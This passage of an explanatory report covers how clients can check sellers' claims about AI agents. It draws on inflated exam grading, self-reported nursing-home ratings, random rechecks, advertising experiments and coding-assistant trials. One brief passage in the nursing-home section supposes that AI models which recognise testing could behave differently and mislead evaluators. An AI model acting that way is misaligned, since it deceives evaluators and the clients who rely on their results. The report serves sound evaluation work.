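An inflated pass raised a pupil's chance of graduating within four years by about 17 percentage points. Across the city, that meant around 1,000 extra graduates a year. Dee and colleagues cite a Swedish study by Diamond and Persson, in which an inflated score led to an extra six months to a year of education. They also cite a study by Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut, in which cameras in Romanian exam halls reduced cheating but also reduced poor pupils' access to college.

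Inflation harmed other pupils by passing them. It lowered the chance that a pupil took all the courses required for the advanced diploma by about ten percentage points, though this estimate is imprecise. Pupils who failed usually had to study the material again. Of those who no longer received an inflated pass after 2011, roughly half retook the exam, passed within two years and graduated. Some were better prepared for advanced maths than they would have been if they had been given three extra marks.

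Among pupils who had narrowly failed, Black and Hispanic pupils and those with poor behaviour records were less likely to get the extra marks. But Black pupils were more likely to score near the pass mark, so overall the practice slightly narrowed the gap in graduation rates between Black and white pupils.

The case for leniency is much weaker for an AI agent than for a pupil. A pupil who narrowly fails may lose a diploma and years of earnings, while an agent goes back to its developer for repairs. An inflated pass removes the reason to make those repairs, and the client's customers bear the consequences. Rigid pass marks are still open to a fair objection, because an agent scoring 79 isn't noticeably worse than one scoring 80. If the fee rose gradually with the score, a single point would be worth less, and the grader would have less reason to add one.

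### Nursing homes that graded themselves

US nursing homes had a more obvious commercial interest in their grades, because families use them to choose a home. Since 2008, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, has given each home one to five stars. The stars combine inspectors' findings with ratings for staffing and quality of care, which have relied largely on what homes report (Advisory Board, 2021).

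For ten years, nursing homes reported their own staffing figures, which covered about two weeks around an inspection. After the ratings began, these figures were less closely related to what homes spent on staff, according to *The Relationship Between Reported Staffing and Expenditures in Nursing Homes*. In April 2018, CMS switched to payroll records, which homes submit every quarter and CMS can audit (CMS's *Transition to Payroll-Based Journal (PBJ) Staffing Measures* (2018)).

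Researchers from Harvard and Vanderbilt compared the two sources for 15,399 homes. According to *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* in McKnight's, 70% of the homes had reported more staff than their payrolls showed, and the discrepancy was largest at for-profit homes. David Grabowski, one of the researchers, offered two explanations in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019): homes had reported the old figures themselves, and they had brought in unusually large numbers of staff around inspections.

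The extra nurses really were there that fortnight, so the reporting wasn't false, but the figures were a poor guide to an ordinary weekend. AI models that recognise when someone is testing them could mislead an evaluator in the same way, even if the evaluator is honest. The payroll records solved the problem by covering every day of the year. The equivalent for an AI agent is to sample its normal work afterwards, without announcing which week will count.

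The Center for Medicare Advocacy reported that CMS adjusted the thresholds so that the ratings looked much the same immediately after the switch to better data. This was arguably reasonable, since homes had not become worse overnight and the stars mainly serve to compare them. But a family looking only at the stars would not have learned that most homes had overstated their staffing.

CMS did lower some ratings later. In July 2018, it gave 1,387 of 15,616 nursing homes its lowest staffing rating because they had gone many days without a registered nurse or had failed to supply records it could verify. About half of the 1,387 also lost stars in their overall rating (KFF Health News). Kramer (2019) calculated in *Why is CMS emphasizing staffing more in the Five-Star ratings* that new scoring rules in April 2019 lowered the average staffing rating by 0.3 stars. An AI company that adopts a stricter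 grader could similarly lower its pass mark to keep its results steady.

Nursing homes continued to report on much of their own quality of care, including serious falls. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023) checked these reports against hospital bills. When a resident goes to hospital with a broken hip, the hospital bills Medicare, and the home must record the fall. Between 2011 and 2017, homes recorded only 60% of almost 99,000 such falls. They recorded 68% of severe pressure ulcers.

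Homes that recorded fewer than half of their serious falls averaged 3.69 stars for quality of care, compared with 3.52 for homes that recorded more than 80%. Inspectors gave the first group 2.69 stars and the second 2.84. These differences are small, and for pressure ulcers, the homes that recorded poorly scored slightly better even with inspectors. States whose homes were good at recording falls tended to be worse at recording ulcers, which doesn't fit a simple division between honest and dishonest homes. Some of the missing reports are probably due to bad record-keeping.

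The problem has persisted. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, an investigation by the US health department's inspector general, used hospital bills from July 2022 to June 2023. Homes had not reported nearly 18,400 of 42,000 serious falls, according to the Long Term Care Community Coalition's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025). The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report these falls, so a family that chose a home for its low rate may have chosen one that reported falls poorly.

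CMS has been slower to replace these self-reports than it was with staffing. It has designed a new measure of falls that adds hospital bills to the homes' own reports, but as of March 2026 it had not adopted the measure for the star ratings (LeadingAge Minnesota, *The Future of the Falls with Major Injury Quality Measure*, 2026). According to *Hybrid Quality Measures* (Cantinieri, 2026), CMS began combining the two sources in January for a measure of antipsychotic drug use and plans to do the same for falls.

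### Rechecking the graders of AI agents

The auditors in Gujarat wanted factories to hire them again, and nursing homes wanted to fill beds. Most of New York's teachers seem to have gained nothing from inflating scores, so their motive is harder to explain. They inflated 60% of near misses before the government began judging schools on exam results, and 42% afterwards. In a randomised trial of school bonuses based partly on exam results, eligible schools inflated slightly less than the others. Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers probably just wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. Where the relevant teachers at a school had all left, the old rate of inflation in their subject barely predicted the new one, so inflating scores seems to have been a habit of particular groups of colleagues.

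An engineer who has spent a year on an AI agent may give it the benefit of the doubt for similar reasons, whether or not a bonus depends on the score. Rules about money, such as the fee rule for rating analysts, would not prevent that. A grader from outside the team who doesn't know which agent did the work would probably prevent it.

Clients can look for bunching too. If an agent's work needs 80 points to pass and a thousand marked tasks include hardly any scores of 78 or 79, the client should ask why. But an agent, unlike a New York pupil, may be able to aim for the pass mark. One of Mercor's agents that revises its work until a check reaches 0.8 will produce many scores just above 0.8 even if the grader isn't generous. Factories in Gujarat could also have aimed just below the legal limit, and only the repeat measurements showed that they hadn't. Checking for bunching also misses a grader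 who adds five points to everything, since that shifts all the scores without leaving a gap. The check is an easy way to decide where to look, but a second grader is needed to establish whether the scores are inflated.

Random rechecks are more generally useful, and they work best against the systematic inflation that a grader's concern for reputation may not deter. If someone rechecks a random share r of all grades, and the seller has inflated k of them, the chance of rechecking at least one inflated grade is approximately

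1 − (1 − r)^k

At Gujarat's recheck rate of 20%, a single inflated grade has a 20% chance of being rechecked. The chance that at least one is rechecked rises to 89% with ten inflated grades and 99% with twenty. A client with thousands of grades could recheck far fewer than 20% of them. The rechecker must apply the client's standard rather than the seller's.

Rechecking is also less precise for an AI agent's work than for waste water, because two competent lawyers may disagree about a brief, whereas two competent chemists should get similar readings from the same outlet. A single disagreement is therefore poor evidence that a grader was lenient. If a client pays graders for accuracy, it should base the pay on the average difference across many pieces of work, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and rotate the recheckers so that graders don't just learn one person's tastes.

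Where possible, the client should also check grades against records that someone other than the seller keeps for another purpose. Hospital bills for broken hips, for example, could serve as a check on nursing homes because hospitals filed them to get paid.

An evaluator can catch a false result by repeating a developer's test of whether a model deceives its users. Rechecking helps less with judgments about catastrophic risk, because nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe the way an engineering college can remeasure a factory's pollution.

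## Measuring improvement with a control group in advertising and coding tools

Rechecking can show that a score is accurate, but an accurate score can rise for reasons unrelated to the agent. A seller that has just updated its agent has an incentive to credit the update for any increase. To measure the update's effect, the client needs to know what the score would have been without it, and can estimate this with a control group.

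### Why a rising score proves little

Suppose a retailer's AI agent handles order questions and refund disputes. The agent's seller updates it in February, and the share of satisfied customers rises from 70% in January to 78% in March.

Easier cases could explain much of this. If the agent satisfies 85% of customers with order questions and 55% of those with refund disputes, an even mix gives 70%. Once the Christmas returns are over, order questions might make up 70% of cases, which would raise satisfaction to 76% with no change in the agent. The season can also affect satisfaction when the mix stays the same, because refunds arrive faster when the warehouse is less busy, and customers are happier with the same answer.

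Letting customers choose which version to use can also bias the comparison. If the retailer offers the new version through a button marked "Try our new assistant", confident customers with simple questions may be the most likely to click, and they would probably have been easier to satisfy anyway.

Random assignment deals with all of these problems. In March, the retailer's software sends half of its customers to the updated agent and half to the old one, chosen by chance. The two groups then have the same season and, apart from luck, the same mix of cases and customers. If the updated agent satisfies 78% and the old one 76%, then

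effect of the update = 78% − 76% = 2 percentage points

In the before-and-after comparison, the update appeared to add 8 points. If the contract set a bonus of $5,000 per point, the retailer would have paid the seller $40,000 for an improvement worth $10,000.

### How many conversations a test needs

A difference of 2 points could also be luck, so the test has to be large enough. By the usual standards, a test should have only a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (its significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (its power). The number of conversations needed in each group is approximately

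n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the average satisfaction rate of the two groups and d is the difference to detect, both written as fractions. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, where 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and 0.84 to 80% power. In the example,

16 × 0.77 × 0.23/0.02² ≈ 7,100

The retailer therefore needs about 14,200 conversations in all. Even then, the margin of error on a measured difference of 2 points would be about 1.4 points.

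A retailer with 1,000 conversations a day could finish the test in about two weeks. One with 2,000 a month would need seven months, by which time the seller might have replaced the update. With 1,000 conversations in each group, the smaller retailer could reliably detect only effects of about 5 points or more.

These figures assume that every customer answers the satisfaction question. If only one in five answers, the test needs 35,500 conversations per group, and the people who answer may not be typical. A measure from the retailer's records, such as whether the customer got in touch again within seven days, covers every customer.

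Some clients will be reluctant to keep a promising update from half their customers. They can use a smaller control group, but the test then takes longer. With 10% of conversations in the control group, the test needs about 39,000 conversations in total.

### What Facebook's experiments found

Online advertising platforms have the same conflict of interest as companies that grade their own AI agents, because they measure how well the advertisements they sell work. Facebook offers qualifying advertisers a free tool for experiments, which randomly assigns the people an advertiser wants to reach to a test group or a control group. People in the control group never see the campaign. When the advertiser wins the automatic auction for a space on a control user's screen, Facebook shows the runner-up's advertisement instead.

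Few advertisers ran experiments with a control group when Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues examined 15 such experiments in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2018). More often, advertisers compared people who had seen an advertisement with similar people who had not. But Facebook's software tends to show advertisements to people it predicts will buy, and people who are online more see more of them. Many of the people who saw an advertisement would have bought the product anyway.

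One retailer's campaign covered 25.5 million users. In the test group, 0.045% bought something, compared with 0.033% of the control group, a difference of 0.012 percentage points. Only 37% of the test group saw the advertisement, so the extra purchases must have come from them. Dividing 0.012 by 0.37 gives an increase of about 0.033 percentage points among the people who saw it. Of those people, 0.079% bought something, so about 0.046% would have done so without the campaign. The campaign raised their purchases by 73%, with a 95% interval from 49% to 103%.

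Within the test group, people who had not seen the advertisement bought at a rate of 0.025%, compared with 0.079% for those who had. Comparing these rates gives an apparent increase of 216%, about three times the real effect. (Gordon and colleagues give 316%, apparently because they reported the ratio of the rates instead of the increase.) Matching people by age and gender did not help, giving 222%. Adjustments using everything the researchers knew about each user gave estimates between 37% and 100%.

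The errors were much larger for other campaigns. In one, the experiment measured an increase of 2.4%, while the closest adjusted estimate was 1,306%. Facebook had shown that advertisement to only 6.6% of the test group, so its software could be very selective in picking likely buyers. In half of the 14 experiments that measured purchases, the adjusted estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. They were usually too high, but sometimes too low.

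A larger study, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), tested whether better data would solve the problem. It used 663 Facebook experiments and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. The table shows the median increase according to each method.

| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Better adjusted method | Other adjusted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
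| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, even the better method's median estimate was nearly five times too high. The researchers doubt that advertisers or measurement companies could do better, since they usually have less data than Facebook. A seller of AI agents that compares customers who chose its agent with customers who phoned will normally know far less about them than Facebook knows about its users.

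### When the platform runs the experiment

An experiment prevents the platform's targeting from distorting the result, but the platform still controls the experiment. Facebook assigns users to the test and control groups, decides which advertisements they see and supplies the code that records purchases on the advertiser's website. The advertiser can check the total recorded purchases against its own sales, but it can't easily tell whether the two groups were comparable at the start.

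In the 15 earlier experiments, Gordon and colleagues found no sign that Facebook had assigned users improperly. They could check because they had Facebook's data, and two of them worked at the company. The two academics on the team had no financial interest in Facebook and took no payment from it.

In six of the 14 experiments on purchases, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance at the usual 5% level, which was an unfavorable result for Facebook's advertising. Even so, Facebook benefits if advertisers conclude that they should trust its experiments over outside measurement companies' estimates. That conclusion is probably right, given the size of the errors, but it makes advertisers more dependent on the company selling the advertisements.

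The experiments studied may also be unrepresentative. Advertisers in the 2022 study had chosen to run experiments, and Gordon and colleagues warn that results may differ for advertisers who don't.

An advertiser can create the control group itself by switching off its advertisements in randomly chosen regions, then use its own records to compare sales there with sales elsewhere. Gordon and colleagues cite a search advertising study by Blake, Nosko and Tadelis that randomised across 210 media markets. Such tests are less precise than tests that randomise users, because there are far fewer regions than users.

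The buyer of an AI agent is in a better position because it can assign each customer to the old or new version before the conversation reaches the seller. But the seller would still run both versions and could let the old one deteriorate. If the old version's results drop when the test starts, the buyer should find out why before crediting the new one with an improvement.

### Two trials of coding assistants

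GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, sells a coding assistant called Copilot. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of Copilot from just before its general release. One of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, two at GitHub and one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and gave 45 of them Copilot. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

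The trial had a clear outcome, because a program had to pass twelve automatic tests and software recorded the time. But the researchers chose a small, self-contained task, paid more for speed and did not measure the quality of the code. The average times cover only the 35 people in each group who finished. They exclude ten people with Copilot and 15 without it, so the remaining groups may no longer have been equivalent.

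*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a very different trial at METR, which does not sell coding tools. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

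The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Programmers in the GitHub trial instead underestimated their gain, putting it at 35% when the measured gain was 56%. A customer's sincere testimonial is therefore weak evidence of how much a tool helped, even when the customer has used it for hours.

Both trials used random assignment, and both results could be right. Writing a new web server is a common exercise that probably appeared many times in the model's training data. METR's developers were changing projects they already knew well, which had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR's trial was also small, and its developers reported their own times.

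Later studies mostly found smaller gains than GitHub's. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites field experiments by Cui and colleagues in which output rose by an average of 26%. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Google researchers found that developers at their own company were about 21% faster with AI on a set task. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), every later study of a broader population has found a smaller gain than GitHub's. Google also sells AI tools, so the seller's involvement alone can't explain GitHub's high result. The simplicity of GitHub's task probably contributed.

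### METR's later results

METR's 2025 result applies to tools that developers have since replaced. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The 95% intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

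METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

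The median respondent to a survey published in May (METR, 2026) reported working three times as fast with AI. METR doubts that such large estimates are accurate. Its own staff, who knew about the gap found in 2025 between what people believed and what was measured, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work.

METR has since tried giving everyone AI and varying only the model. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned people to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

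This design suits a client that wants to judge an update, because nobody has to give up AI. It can't show whether either version is better than no AI, and a result from one task may not apply to others.

### More code, fewer finished products

Two large studies in 2026 followed developers at work without randomly assigning tools. Their results show how much the measured benefit depends on the choice of outcome.

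*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that in June 2025 set a target of doubling output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests (proposed code changes). By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

Early adopters of AI were already submitting far more pull requests than their coworkers before they adopted it, so a direct comparison would have overstated the tools' effect. He and colleagues instead measured how each developer's output changed after adoption, relative to coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. They attributed an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI.

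The rest of the rise reached all developers at about the same time. Some of it may also have come from AI, for example from automated code reviewers, so the total effect could be between 1.5 and 2.09 times. The estimate also depends on the statistical method. When He and colleagues treated adoption as a single step, their methods gave average gains of 14% to 42%.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the count did not capture a fall in human review, from 89% of pull requests to 68%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of the changes, which is reassuring, although some faults take longer to appear. The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. This difference fits the contrast between GitHub's trial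 and METR's first one.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from the same week of the previous year, because many developers in the current year might have been using AI without leaving a public trace. This accounts for the season, but other changes between the two years could be mistaken for effects of AI. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI. The table shows output after developers had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

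| Outcome | Output as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

A seller could truthfully advertise 17 times as much code to a client that will get 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern at 718 firms, where slower code review offset part of the gain from AI agents.

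Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally grown, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. That evidence is weaker because it has no control group, and good new apps may take longer than three months to find users.

### What to settle before the test

A client and a seller should agree on one main outcome before either sees any results, because a seller with many to choose from can usually find one that looks good. If an update has no effect on any of ten unrelated outcomes, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. For a customer-service agent, the main outcome could be the share of customers who don't need help again within seven days, through any channel. A count of resolutions, like the ones Intercom and Zendesk bill for, is closer to a count of pull requests.

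The client should do the random assignment itself, by customer rather than by conversation, so that returning customers get the same version. The analysis must keep all customers in their original groups, even those who demanded to speak to a person after one message. Dropping them would favour whichever version drove away more of the difficult customers. It would also repeat the problem METR had with developers who left tasks unfinished.

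The two sides also need to set the size and end date of the test in advance. If the update has no effect, but the seller checks the results ten times and stops as soon as they look significant, the chance of a false success rises from 5% to about 19%. A very short test can also be unfair to the seller. At the company studied by He and colleagues, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached 1.5 times its original level only with continued use. A test of an agent should run for whole weeks and leave time for customers to come back with the same problem.

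Someone other than the seller should analyse the data without knowing which group got the update. If the client pays by results and a lot of money is at stake, the analyst should be an outsider.

The analyst also needs the right to publish unwelcome findings. The company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data sells software for tracking engineers' work, and it could review their paper only to protect proprietary information. METR had less freedom when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help competitors.
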